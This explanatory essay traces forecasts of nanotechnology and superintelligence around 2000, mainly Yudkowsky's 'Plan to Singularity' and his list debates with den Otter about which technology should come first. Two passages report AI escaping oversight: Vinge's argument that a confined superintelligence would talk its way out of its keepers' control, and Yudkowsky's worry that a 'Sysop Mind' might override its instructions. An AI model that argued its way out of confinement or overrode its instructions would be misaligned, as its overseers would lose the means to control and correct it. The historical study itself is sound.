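# Predicted arrival dates of nanotechnology and superintelligence, and the case for urgency in AI safety

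## The technologies, the people and the kinds of date

Around the year 2000, a small circle of programmers, philosophers and science-fiction writers argued about what humanity should do before molecular nanotechnology and superintelligence arrived. Molecular nanotechnology would let people build almost anything atom by atom, including weapons. Superintelligence would be a mind far more capable than any human mind. Several of them later founded the field of AI safety, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing great harm. Their early views of what to work on, and how fast, depended heavily on when they expected each technology to arrive.

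Eliezer Yudkowsky left the fullest record of such an argument. On 1 January 2000, aged twenty, he published *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a book-length plan for creating a mind smarter than any human. He set 2010 as the date for finishing the work because he thought nanotechnological weapons might otherwise destroy the world first. By 2023 he was publicly calling for a halt to advanced AI development, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology of the organisation he co-founded.

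### The technologies

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, set out the idea of molecular nanotechnology in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed programmable molecular machines, which he named assemblers, that would hold reactive molecules in position and bond them one after another into a larger product. Assemblers could also build more assemblers, so a tiny initial quantity could grow into a factory. Molecular nanotechnology is different from the materials science that companies now sell as nanotechnology, such as coatings and fine powders.

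The proposal raised fears of grey goo and nanowar. Grey goo is an accident in which self-replicating nanomachines consume the environment and nobody can control them. Nanowar is the large-scale military use of nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought nanowar was much more likely and more deadly than grey goo, and his plan mainly responds to it.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave what became the standard definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social ability, wisdom and creative work in science among those fields. A program that beats every human at chess does not qualify, and neither does a machine with ordinary human ability in every field. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious and whether it would run on a computer, a network or cultured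 brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had already distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. A human-like mind running a million times faster than ours would be weakly superhuman, while a strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind. He thought the difference was profound, and doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight.

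A seed AI is a proposed route to superintelligence. It starts out less intelligent than a human but redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it passes human level. Yudkowsky considered the best existing example to be Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced novel results in game-playing and circuit design. The reasoning behind seed AI goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

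The speed of that explosion greatly affects what a predicted date means. If self-improvement takes weeks, a working seed and superintelligence arrive in roughly the same year, but if it takes decades, the first date is a poor guide to the second. A project that expects a fast explosion can also aim to build just the seed, a much more modest goal than a finished superintelligence, which is partly why a small team could think the job within reach.

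The word "Singularity" has been used less consistently. Vinge traced it to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s, about technical progress so rapid that human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge narrowed it to the creation, by technology, of greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote that superhumanity was the essence of the Singularity, and that without it the world would merely get a glut of technical riches. Others kept using the word for acceleration in general. A notice on the Foresight Institute's news pages reported that the inventor Ray Kurzweil described a change so rapid that it would rupture human history. The looser usage annoyed Yudkowsky enough that he wrote to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* about it in March 2000. He reposted the letter the following year in *Re* (Yudkowsky, 2001).

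His own usage in the plan was close to Vinge's, meaning the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. This condition is easier to meet than Bostrom's superintelligence. Vinge's is easier still in one respect, because he counted four routes to it, including large computer networks that "wake up", people closely coupled to their machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. A date for Vinge's Singularity is therefore not necessarily a date for AI, and comparisons between early forecasts often involve slightly different events.

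### The people and the places where they met

Good held posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory when he wrote his paper, which opens with a call for haste: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He also gave some thought to safety. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments about danger from AI, Good wrote in 1959 that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that people would have to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he proposed an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, though he granted that the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine might be small.

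In 1986 Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization whose meetings brought together people interested in AI and people interested in molecular machines. Drexler was interested in both. According to Vinge, he expected superhuman intelligence in the near future and considered it a threat, but believed that people could confine it, physically or by rules, and examine its results safely.

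Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, disagreed in an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. He argued that a confined machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers will eventually talk its way out. He also thought that no government could stop the technology, because each advance in automation gives an economic or military advantage to whoever makes it. In his view, humans could choose only the starting conditions. He expected superintelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

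Much of the later discussion took place by email. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to take humanity past its biological limits, and they launched their mailing list in 1991. Muehlhauser credits the list with many ideas that Bostrom and Yudkowsky later developed in public. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) collects messages from September 1998 in which Vinge, Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others debate whether humans could understand their successors at all. A month earlier, in *FAQ*, Bostrom (1998) had posted to the list a definition of superintelligence almost the same as the one in his paper.

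Bostrom came to these questions as an academic philosopher and later worked at Oxford, while Yudkowsky had no academic post. At seventeen, Yudkowsky wrote about the Extropians to a man who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. In that message, *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) called technologies for enhancing intelligence "far more powerful" than nanotechnology and complained that the list's members talked about contacting the man but never did. The same ranking and impatience appear in the plan of 2000.

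In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is now known for its warnings about AI, but its original purpose was to build it. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that from 2000 to 2006 the institute gave its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". According to a 2001 notice that Yudkowsky supplied to the Foresight Institute's news pages, the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become the first mind beyond the human level.

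"Friendly" was already a technical term. Friendly AI meant a superintelligence designed to be benevolent and stay that way, and also the study of how to build one. The same notice mentioned that the institute had begun urging other projects to adopt Friendly AI, so it was concerned with safety almost from the start. In 2000, though, the institute planned to build a superintelligence itself, and safety was a property it wanted that system to have. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes a later shift from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI.

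### Forecast, target and deadline

A year attached to a technology can be a forecast, a target or a deadline. A forecast is an estimate of when the technology will arrive. A target is the date by which its developers intend to finish, whether or not that is the most likely date. A deadline is the date after which finishing is useless because something else has happened first.

Yudkowsky distinguished between these kinds of date in the plan. He set a target date of 2010 for completing the project, with 2005 preferable, and added that this "is not the most likely date, but is the probable deadline" for getting ahead of more destructive technologies. He chose 2010 because he thought it was the deadline. His forecast, given in an appendix, was 2020.

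He gave that forecast in what he called CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity", meaning the date at which a technology would arrive if progress kept its present pace and no other transformative technology came first. The plan was thus to bring forward by ten years an event he otherwise expected in about 2020. Near the start, he described his timeline as "interventionist" and denied that he was projecting the course of the future.

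The deadline also rested on a forecast, but of the rival technology. Yudkowsky thought it about as likely as not that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, or even earlier. He cared about which technology came first, and a single year is a crude way to express that. If nanotechnology has even odds of arriving by 2010, a project that finishes exactly on time in 2010 has even odds of coming second. This may be why he preferred 2005. His statements of the deadline also varied. Elsewhere in the same document, he wrote that it looked more and more like 2005, and that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020.

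Such qualifications are easily lost. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, announced the plan to the Extropians with a target date of 2010, which assumed that work began soon. He said nothing about likelihood, so anyone who read only the announcement could take 2010 for a prediction. Some of his dates were not even targets. A few months earlier, Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H*, had posted a playful "hoped-for timeline" in which the Singularity Institute, which did not yet exist, borrows the planet's spare computing power and tests an AI in July 2007. It would be unfair to score that date as a failed forecast.

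People can also need a forecast of an event for one purpose and a deadline for another. In *Re*, a later message to the list, Yudkowsky explained that he had stopped asking how ludicrous it was to imagine himself ever drawing Social Security, the American state pension, and had started asking when he needed to do things if he wanted to do them before the Singularity. The pension question depends on where most of the probability lies. Work that must be done before the Singularity has to allow for an early arrival, which would ruin it, while a late arrival would only leave time to spare. A person can therefore have good reason to plan for a date well before the midpoint of their forecast, without changing the forecast itself.

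Dates are only one kind of claim about the future. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, counted every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and sorted such statements into four types. Three of them bear directly on the arguments of 2000:

- Timeline predictions give the date of a milestone, for instance that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2000.
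- Scenarios are conditional: if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
- Plans are conditional on somebody's decision: if people scan a human brain and simulate the scan on a computer, they will have built an AI.

The remaining type covers general problems and statements about the field as a whole, including Vinge's objection to confinement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. They also judge experts' timeline predictions to be unreliable, so it helps to know how much of an argument depends on them.

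Good's paper contains both a timeline prediction and a scenario. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and this timeline prediction was wrong. In his scenario, such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion. The missed date doesn't show whether he was right about that.

Yudkowsky's deadline doesn't fit a single category in this scheme because it combines a timeline with a scenario. The timeline was that nanotechnology would probably arrive by about 2010. The scenario was that if it arrived before superintelligence, a war would follow that humanity might not survive. The deadline depends on both claims, though either could be true without the other. His plan added the claim that people who set about building a seed AI in the right way could finish in time, and it could fail even if he was right about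 nanotechnology.

Someone who accepted all of this in 2000 had a strong reason to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. A person who also feared nanowar but expected nanotechnology in 2060 had a few decades for other things, including deciding whether to build a superintelligence at all. What did believing a given date imply about what people should do?

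## The argument for building superintelligence before nanotechnology arrives

Yudkowsky concluded from the dates that humanity was in a race. In *The Plan to Singularity* he wrote that winning required an AI, and that to avoid losing, people had to outrace nanotechnology. He was aiming for a Singularity, by which he meant the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe. Failure was any event that killed all intelligent life in the Solar System, since nobody would be left to bring a Singularity about. He counted a war with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure.

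He did not number his premises, but the argument needs four of them:

1. At the current pace, nanotechnology arrives in about 2010 and AI in about 2020.
2. Unless something intervenes, nanotechnology leads to a war that could kill everyone.
3. Only a superintelligence can end that danger.
4. Money and effort can bring AI forward by ten years, but cannot do the same for mind uploading, which is thirty years behind.

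He concluded that people should finish a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, and that they could not risk being "picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get". The haste follows from the four premises, but the refusal to be picky also depends on how likely a superintelligence is to kill people and how that compares with the alternative. He had spent much of 1999 arguing about this on the Extropians list.

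### How the dates became deadlines

Yudkowsky worked out his deadlines from a list of CRNS dates, each of which assumes that none of the other technologies has arrived yet. His date for AI therefore assumes that programmers don't have nanocomputers, the far faster computers that nanotechnology would make possible. His date for uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, assumes that nobody has nanomachines to scan the brain.

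This assumption helps predict which technology will come first, even though he expected several of them to arrive eventually. Until one arrives, the assumption is true of all of them, so the one with the earliest CRNS date is the most likely to arrive first. After that, the remaining dates are no longer useful, because the first arrival changes the pace of everything else.

| Technology | CRNS date | Years behind nanotechnology |
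|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier | – |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 | 5 |
| AI | 2020 | 10 |
| Headbands that join a mind to a computer | 2020 | 10 |
| People with brains modified in childhood begin to contribute | 2030 | 20 |
| Uploading | 2040 | 30 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 | 50 |

Yudkowsky's date for nanotechnology is the midpoint of a range. He started with 2015, the date *Wired* had attributed to Drexler in 1995, and adjusted it for other experts' guesses and later developments. That gave him a midpoint of 2012, with a 65 percent chance of arrival between 2007 and 2015 and a 95 percent chance between 2002 and 2020. He then moved the midpoint to 2010 or earlier because of news of breakthroughs and large investments. He called his other dates best guesses and put off explaining where he got them.

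AI's developers would have to save ten years to beat nanotechnology. Uploading's developers would have to save thirty, which Yudkowsky thought basically impossible. These gaps alone don't favor AI over the alternatives, because the headbands are also ten years behind nanotechnology and the re-engineered adults, whom he called Zetetics, are only five years behind. So he also had to judge how easily investment could speed up each technology and whether that technology would settle the outcome. Zetetics might be unusually hard to corrupt, but they could help only if a government or company handed its power over to them, and he gave that a "fringe probability".

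D. den Otter (1999), a list member who hoped to be in the first group of people to upload and so become superhuman himself, had been disputing these dates since before the plan appeared. In July 1999 Yudkowsky was still using 2015 for nanotechnology, with AI at 2020 and uploading at 2040. Den Otter asked why uploading should take another 25 years if nanotechnology was as powerful as Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, replied that the 2040 date excluded nanotechnology, and that its arrival would start a new clock, which he called NRNS. On that clock he expected:

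- military attack goo after three months
- spaceships after six months
- shields against grey goo after one year
- a working lunar colony after two years
- uploading after four years

In the same message he admitted that the paper he had cited for the 2040 date did not contain it, but he was sure he had seen the date somewhere, and the plan still used it.

The new timeline changes the case against uploading. If nanotechnology arrived in 2015, uploading would follow in about 2019, a year before his CRNS date for AI. He ruled out uploading mainly because he expected war and did not think the world would last those four years, although the thirty-year gap in the table makes the difficulty of the technology look like the deciding reason.

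### A worked choice between two actions

In an appendix to the plan, Yudkowsky described how he chose between possible futures, a skill he called navigation. In its simplest form, a person multiplies the value they assign to each future by its estimated probability under each action, adds up the results for each action and picks the one with the highest total. In his example, action A1 has a 30 percent probability of leading to nanowar and a 50 percent probability of leading to a Singularity, while for action A2 the probabilities are 20 percent and 45 percent.

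He gave no values for the outcomes, so the example has no answer until somebody supplies them. Let a Singularity be worth 1, a nanowar minus L, and every other future 0. Then:

- A1 is worth 0.50 − 0.30L.
- A2 is worth 0.45 − 0.20L.

A2 lowers the probability of a Singularity by five percentage points and the probability of a nanowar by ten. It is the better action if L is greater than 0.5, meaning that a nanowar is more than half as bad as a Singularity is good. If the two are equally large (L = 1), A2 has an expected value of 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the alternative.

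This version of the sum doesn't fit Yudkowsky's beliefs, though. The chance of neither outcome is 20 percent under A1 and 35 percent under A2. Giving those futures a value of 0 treats them as permanent, but he thought life as we know it had to end, either when people blow themselves up or when they invent better minds.

Suppose an undecided future eventually leads to a Singularity with probability s, and to a nanowar otherwise. The total chance of a Singularity is then 0.50 + 0.20s under A1 and 0.45 + 0.35s under A2, so A2 is better only if s is above one third. L no longer matters, because with only two possible endings the best action is the one that makes a Singularity more likely. In March 1999, in a message that den Otter quoted, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of making it at 30 percent at most. If s is 30 percent, A1 is slightly better, by 56 percent to 55.5, despite its higher immediate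 risk of nanowar, because the undecided future that A2 makes more likely would probably end in nanowar anyway.

The example also leaves out the possibility that the Singularity kills everyone. Suppose a superintelligence is benevolent with probability p and otherwise does as much harm as a nanowar. Yudkowsky accepted something close to that comparison in August 1999, when he wrote that he saw little difference between vaporizing the Earth and toasting it to charcoal. A Singularity is then worth p − (1 − p)L instead of 1. In the original version, where undecided futures count as 0, A2 becomes the better action when L exceeds 0.2 if p is 50 percent, or about 0.035 if p is 10 percent. If p is 10 percent and L exceeds one ninth, a Singularity has negative expected value, and a sensible person would try to prevent it.

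He used these figures himself. On benevolence, he said "you might as well flip a coin", and that on some days he would say 30 percent, or 10, or 70. He thought that even at 10 percent, AI was humanity's best chance of survival. Whether that is a good bet depends largely on how certain disaster is otherwise. It makes sense if every undecided future ends in disaster anyway, but it is a terrible bet if people could carry on for a long time without either technology destroying them.

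It also matters who assigns the values. In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that it was not his job to care whether humanity survived, and that he served the Singularity because that seemed the best way to serve whatever was ultimately right, if anything was. Den Otter later warned another list member, Spike Jones, that Yudkowsky cared only about the Singularity and regarded Jones as expendable. The plan is gentler, saying that most Singularitarians want to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible. But taken literally, its definition of success includes a superintelligence that kills everyone, since a powerful mind would still exist to take the next step.

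Yudkowsky said he had never used the arithmetic. He thought getting the relative sizes right to within an order of magnitude was enough, and he warned that if small changes in the model change the advice, navigation is the wrong skill for the decision. His own illustration is that sensitive, since raising s from 30 percent to 35 percent reverses the choice.

### Whether nanotechnology would lead to war

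Yudkowsky changed his mind during 1999 about how nanotechnology would do its damage. On 5 January, *Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999) listed grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology as the most likely causes of disaster. He expected researchers at the Foresight Institute, or at Zyvex, a company trying to develop the technology, to release their results naively, after which someone would reduce the Earth to goo. By November he no longer worried about grey goo, because any half-sane designer could make systems immune to it. He was reading about the two world wars, and he was now sure that people would develop nanotechnological weapons deliberately.

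Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnology could lead to war by comparing it with nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers had deterred each other for decades because each could expect to be destroyed if it attacked. He thought deterrence would fail with nanotechnology because the weapons would be more destructive, their development would give less visible warning, they would be better suited to a first strike, and there would be more to gain from using them. Existing nuclear powers might anticipate this and strike before a rival could finish developing the weapons.

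He took much of this from Mark Gubrud's paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which he called the only halfway sane analysis he had seen. Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories would let a state double its arsenal repeatedly at little cost, so no state could safely start late. As armed forces built up close to each other at sea and in space, whichever side struck first would have an advantage. Older weapons, including nuclear ones, would become vulnerable, and a state that was unsure whether it could still retaliate would have less time to decide.

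Gubrud's paper gives much less support to the rest of Yudkowsky's argument. Gubrud wrote that no country was ahead in a race to develop assemblers "because there isn't any race and no one is even close". He thought the task might take a few decades and billions of dollars, and that it would be foolish to expect a small team to manage it soon. He expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was highly refined. He also discussed a remedy that didn't involve superintelligence, namely arms control, inspection and collective security, but thought this system would collapse if nations kept threatening each other. He considered weapons production run entirely by advanced AI to be destabilizing in the same way as nanotechnology, which raises a difficulty for a plan to start an AI industry.

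On the list, Brown (1999) defended the Foresight Institute, writing that its people took grey goo seriously and had put a good deal of thought into avoiding it. He also denied that a nuclear war would end civilization. At worst, he thought, it would kill a huge number of people and set the world back to 1930s industry for a couple of decades, and people would still reach a Singularity afterwards. He still supported the plan, and in the same message he asked where he could sign up for Yudkowsky's AI project, so that the project would have a decent chance of producing something sane if Yudkowsky were hit by a truck halfway through.

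Drexler's alternative to racing was to prepare defences in advance. The best-known proposal was for active shields, defensive nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous ones much as an immune system attacks germs. Yudkowsky granted that shields might cope with malfunctioning assemblers, but called them "a pipe dream" against a military attack. In another message that month, he complained that nobody had proposed a shield that could withstand nuclear weapons, and said someone had called this objection unfair. He wrote that offensive technology was already far enough ahead of defence to destroy civilization, and that he expected the problem to get worse.

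Anders Sandberg (1999), another contributor, was at least trying to work out the details of active shields with a colleague, Henrik Öhrström. He reported that effective attack machines and effective immune systems were both "rather nontrivial" to design. If attackers also face hard design problems, it is less obvious that they must win, or that they would be ready within months. But his brief report described unfinished work, and it didn't show that the shields would succeed either.

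Three days after his first message, Brown listed what would have to be true for nanotechnology to bring about doomsday. Automated engineering would have to be much easier than nanotechnology, and so arrive well before it. Computers fast enough to design advanced nanotechnology would have to exist years before the first general-purpose assembler. People would then have designs ready to build, and the first assembler could overturn the whole social and political system at once. Even then, he wrote, there might or might not be survivors. Without those conditions, governments would have more time to react.

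Yudkowsky's own predictions included an outcome other than war. In August he imagined Zyvex succeeding and the United States government confiscating everything. The government would then either conquer the world or keep the secret until it leaked and somebody launched a nuclear strike. He expected either a dictatorship or a nanowar. A world dictatorship would be dreadful, but people would be alive in it, and he did not say why it couldn't keep the technology under control.

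In the plan he admitted, "I find it difficult to visualize the specific descent into chaos." He had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what it could do at each stage, or how long the software would take to write. He found it difficult to imagine how any individual would react, let alone a government. Yet less than five months earlier he had told den Otter that attack goo would take three months and spaceships six, figures that can only have been guesses without such an account.

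He was also less sure about extinction than his summary suggests. His projection of the future without intervention ends with nanotechnological weapons destroying the world, but a few lines later he wrote that most people would probably be casualties and that there was "a significant probability" of humanity being wiped out. That probability is reason enough to make preventing the war a priority, but it does not justify accepting any kind of superintelligence regardless of how likely it is to kill everyone.

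### Den Otter's case for nanotechnology first

Den Otter thought Yudkowsky had the order backwards. In the March 1999 exchange, he described a nanotechnology war as fairly dumb people using fairly dumb technology, and superintelligence as a threat beyond anyone's imagination. He thought people could hide from nanomachines, fight them or leave the planet. When Yudkowsky said that humanity was in no position to be choosy about its Singularity, den Otter answered, "We _must_ be choosy." He wanted a space vehicle, or a basic colony on Mars, that could support people for at least ten years while research on uploading continued.

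In August den Otter also pointed out that more than fifty years had passed without a nuclear war and that terrorists had not used nuclear or biological weapons. He thought most people would survive even a full-scale nuclear war and some would probably survive grey goo, whereas a malevolent AI would kill everybody. By November he was "pretty sure" that the chance of a fully rational AI killing everyone was "99.something %", according to a message that Yudkowsky quoted in his reply. He thought humanity would have "a fighting chance" if nanotechnology came first.

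Yudkowsky replied that somebody who claims 99 percent certainty on a controversial question, with no immediate evidence, is more likely to be totally wrong than somebody who claims 70 percent. This is a fair criticism of den Otter's confidence, but his case doesn't need such a high number. Yudkowsky himself had given even odds that the superintelligence would not be benevolent.

His other reply in that message is better. He pointed out that if humanity survives nanotechnology, it will still face a greater-than-human intelligence sooner or later. Putting nanotechnology first therefore adds a danger without removing the danger from superintelligence. But a benevolent superintelligence that came first could protect people from nanotechnology.

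The two orders of arrival can be compared by humanity's chance of survival. If superintelligence comes first, that chance is p, the probability that the superintelligence is benevolent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive it, with probability q, and then survive a later superintelligence, with probability r, so the chance is q × r. If waiting doesn't change the odds of surviving superintelligence, r equals p, and building superintelligence first is at least as good, however small p is. Waiting is better only if it improves those odds enough to offset the danger of nanotechnology. If p is 10 percent and q is 50 percent, r must be above 20 percent. If p is still 10 percent but q is 5 percent, waiting is worse even if the later superintelligence is certain to be benevolent.

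This explains why Yudkowsky told den Otter in March to create an AI as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of the odds that it would be hostile. He thought that escaping to Mars had effectively no chance of success and that delay greatly increased the probability of a killing war, which amounted to assuming that q was tiny. Den Otter thought q was large, and they had only rough historical analogies and their own guesses about unbuilt weapons to settle the disagreement.

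They also disagreed about whether anybody could raise r. In July Yudkowsky had given 1 percent as an extremely optimistic estimate of den Otter's chance of being among the first to upload, and 10 percent as an extremely pessimistic estimate of the chance that AI would be benevolent. He concluded that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI. Den Otter answered that many people could upload at the same moment, so that no one person gained control. He expected the altruists among them to protect the rest of humanity, and put the chance of survival above 10 percent for everyone and at up to 50 percent for the participants. Yudkowsky thought it much more likely that uploading would change their personalities beyond recognition, which would leave humanity no safer than with an AI. He added that a plan with so many preconditions gave nuclear war or grey goo more chance to come first.

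Yudkowsky's more general point was that nobody could do much to change the odds. If all advanced minds converge on the same goals, their makers' intentions won't affect the result, and a person who uploads will end up no kinder than an AI. He thought that whether a superintelligence would be friendly was already fixed, though unknown, and that taking more time couldn't change it. On that view, r equals p and delay has no benefit. If research could make a superintelligence safer, delay would have a benefit that he didn't account for.

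By March 2000, Yudkowsky had begun to consider goals that a designer could choose. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) suggested that if advanced minds do not all converge on one goal, people could build a "Sysop Mind" that followed a set of instructions for lack of anything better to do. It would offer everyone, including den Otter, the chance to upload and upgrade, and would prevent the results from harming anyone. He thought a seed AI with such instructions was realistically possible before 2015, unlike uploading a thousand people at once. He still acknowledged a significant chance that the AI would override its instructions.

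A contributor who signed as bbrown thought that den Otter and Yudkowsky were missing the point. He wrote in November 1999 that if a seed AI was possible, nobody's choices could prevent it, because computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence already existed. In that case, he expected the first superintelligence to arrive decades before uploading. This argument weakens den Otter's hope of holding AI back, but it leaves open whether AI would come before nanotechnology, which Yudkowsky wanted to influence.

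Yudkowsky opposed holding back either technology. When Den Otter asked why he did nothing to stop nanotechnology if he believed it would blow up the world, Yudkowsky answered that he could influence only the most responsible researchers, so stopping them would leave the technology to somebody worse. He added that attacks on nanotechnology researchers would invite attacks on AI researchers. He made a similar point in the plan about people who preferred uploading to AI. Even if uploaded human minds became kinder superintelligences, he argued, sabotaging AI would start a fight that made both kinds of Singularity less likely and nanowar more likely.

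### Whether effort could gain ten years

Yudkowsky thought AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to speed up. He did not expect a private team to move fast enough, so he proposed to start an industry. Volunteers would write the core of an AI system as open-source software, which anyone can read and improve. Its first use would be to help programmers find errors and write software more cheaply. Information technology made up half of all capital expenditure in the United States, he wrote, so companies would have good reason to adopt the tools and pay for better ones. The project would then use what the industry had learned to build the seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers. (A note that he added after founding the Singularity Institute says that the industry may be unnecessary.)

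AI also had practical advantages over changing human brains. Neurosurgery to increase intelligence would need a complete hospital and brain-imaging equipment, and uploading would need a huge laboratory or nanotechnology. He expected most governments to ban brain enhancement, and they could find and close such facilities, but people could at least try to run an AI over a network of home computers with encrypted connections. Children with modified brains would also take years to grow up.

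Yudkowsky asked for few resources at the start. His best guess was that the project needed about $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. The money would support one developer working on a new programming language while he worked on the AI. The two of them were supposed to make something useful enough to attract everyone else, since he did not expect two programmers to bring about the Singularity. The ten-year gain depended on attracting those people quickly.

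His stated odds of success were not high. In March 1999 his most optimistic date for the seed AI was 2006, and he thought nanowar was possible from 2003. In August he wrote that trying to develop a 2020 technology before a 2015 one was already pushing his estimate of success into the 30-percent range. By January 2000 he had moved nanotechnology to 2010 and left AI at 2020, which doubled the gap from five years to ten. He called a 2005 deadline "damned tenuous", though not impossible. He wanted to go ahead because every alternative looked worse, and that judgment depended on how certain nanowar was.

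Investment could also speed up nanotechnology. Announcements of large investments were among his reasons for moving its predicted arrival to an earlier date. The tools his industry was meant to sell might help nanotechnology along too, because they were to have a built-in ability to optimize designs in whatever field a customer chose, and Brown's conditions for a nanotechnological doomsday begin with automated engineering. An unfinished AI could therefore hasten nanotechnology without being able to protect anyone from it. CRNS dates don't account for this, because they are estimated as if each technology had no effect on the others until it arrived.

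In August, Yudkowsky wrote that perhaps any technology that could save the world could blow it up two years before it could save it. He hoped that self-improving AI would be an exception, jumping so sharply from below human level to far above it that no intermediate stage would be both dangerous and controllable for long.

### Plans in case nanotechnology came first

If nanotechnology came first, his priority was for some part of humanity to survive, most likely in a space station. The station would have to support life indefinitely, allow its population to grow, be away from the fighting, and exist before military nanotechnology did. He proposed doing as much of the design as possible in advance, perhaps starting with a paper on what a station would need. Having the station ready in time would be hard on his own timetable, which has attack goo arriving three months before spaceships and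 almost two years before a lunar colony.

Yudkowsky thought the most effective fallback was to design a seed AI for nanocomputers in advance, without running it. The AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching vastly more possibilities, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did. By his figures, Deep Blue examined two billion moves per second when it beat Garry Kasparov, who examined two per second. If speed alone could bring the AI to human level, a Singularity could follow almost as soon as nanocomputers existed. He expected nanocomputers to be among the first products of nanotechnology, and thought Zyvex would let fellow transhumanists use them.

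He had been much gloomier a year earlier. In January 1999 he wrote that seed AIs designed to run on unlimited computing power would need months of debugging, and that someone would destroy the Earth in the meantime. Designing the AIs in advance might shorten the debugging, but nobody could do the final testing until the nanocomputers arrived.

Another fallback, which he called emergency neurotranscendence, was to use nanomachines to enhance a human brain so that its owner could write the seed AI or find another solution. This would require machines that could work safely inside the body, and he expected weapons that work in the open air to come sooner.

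Finally, he planned for a nuclear war set off by nanotechnology, or even by the prospect of it. By now he agreed with Brown that such a war would probably not wipe out humanity. It would set people back ten to fifty years, after which they would face the same race again. In his reply to Brown, he had guessed that the resources for nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet, and that fear of technology would hold back intelligence enhancement more than weapons development. So he suggested storing knowledge about AI and computer hardware somewhere that might escape the war, such as Australia, to give AI a better start the second time.

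## Why nanotechnology was expected by about 2010, and what happened

Molecular nanotechnology had not arrived by 2010, so Yudkowsky never needed his fallback plans, and by 2026 nobody had built an assembler. His forecast assumed that the technology was both physically possible and near. Drexler had argued in great detail that it was possible. The evidence that it was near was much weaker, and people often tried to make up for this with arguments that supported only the claim that it was possible.

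### From possible to near

Drexler argued that the laws of physics must allow molecular machines, because living cells already use them to build proteins from genetic instructions. The first chapter of his *Engines of Creation* opens with a remark by Kevin Ulmer of the Genex Corporation, who called protein engineering the first major step towards structuring matter atom by atom. Drexler expected later machines to use much stiffer materials than protein, and in *Nanosystems* (1992) he analysed how they could work. J. Storrs Hall, another advocate, also bases his predictions on "absolutely standard physics, quantum mechanics, and chemistry", according to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring*.

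Drexler knew that none of this gives a date. In 1991 he and his co-authors published a popular book whose chapter on timing, the Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, explains that people can calculate how a molecular machine will behave, but that timetables "can only be guessed at". They asked whether development would take ten, fifty or a hundred years, and did not choose an answer. They also noted that Leonardo da Vinci's ball bearings and Charles Babbage's mechanical computer were workable designs, but never worked in their inventors' lifetimes because nobody could make the parts precisely enough.

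Their one argument for optimism was that scientists tend to underestimate what their own field can achieve, because they can't foresee the tools that other fields will give them. Mark Pearson, a molecular biologist at Du Pont, told them that in the 1950s working out the structure of a single protein could take a whole career. By the time of the book it sometimes took a few months. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but we can't use it to predict when they will come.

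Other people were quicker to treat the remaining work as routine. In Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, a listener summarizes Drexler's position as being that "we have all of the basic research breakthroughs" and only need to apply them. If that were true, the wait might well have been short. But building the first machine of its kind out of molecules could easily require more breakthroughs.

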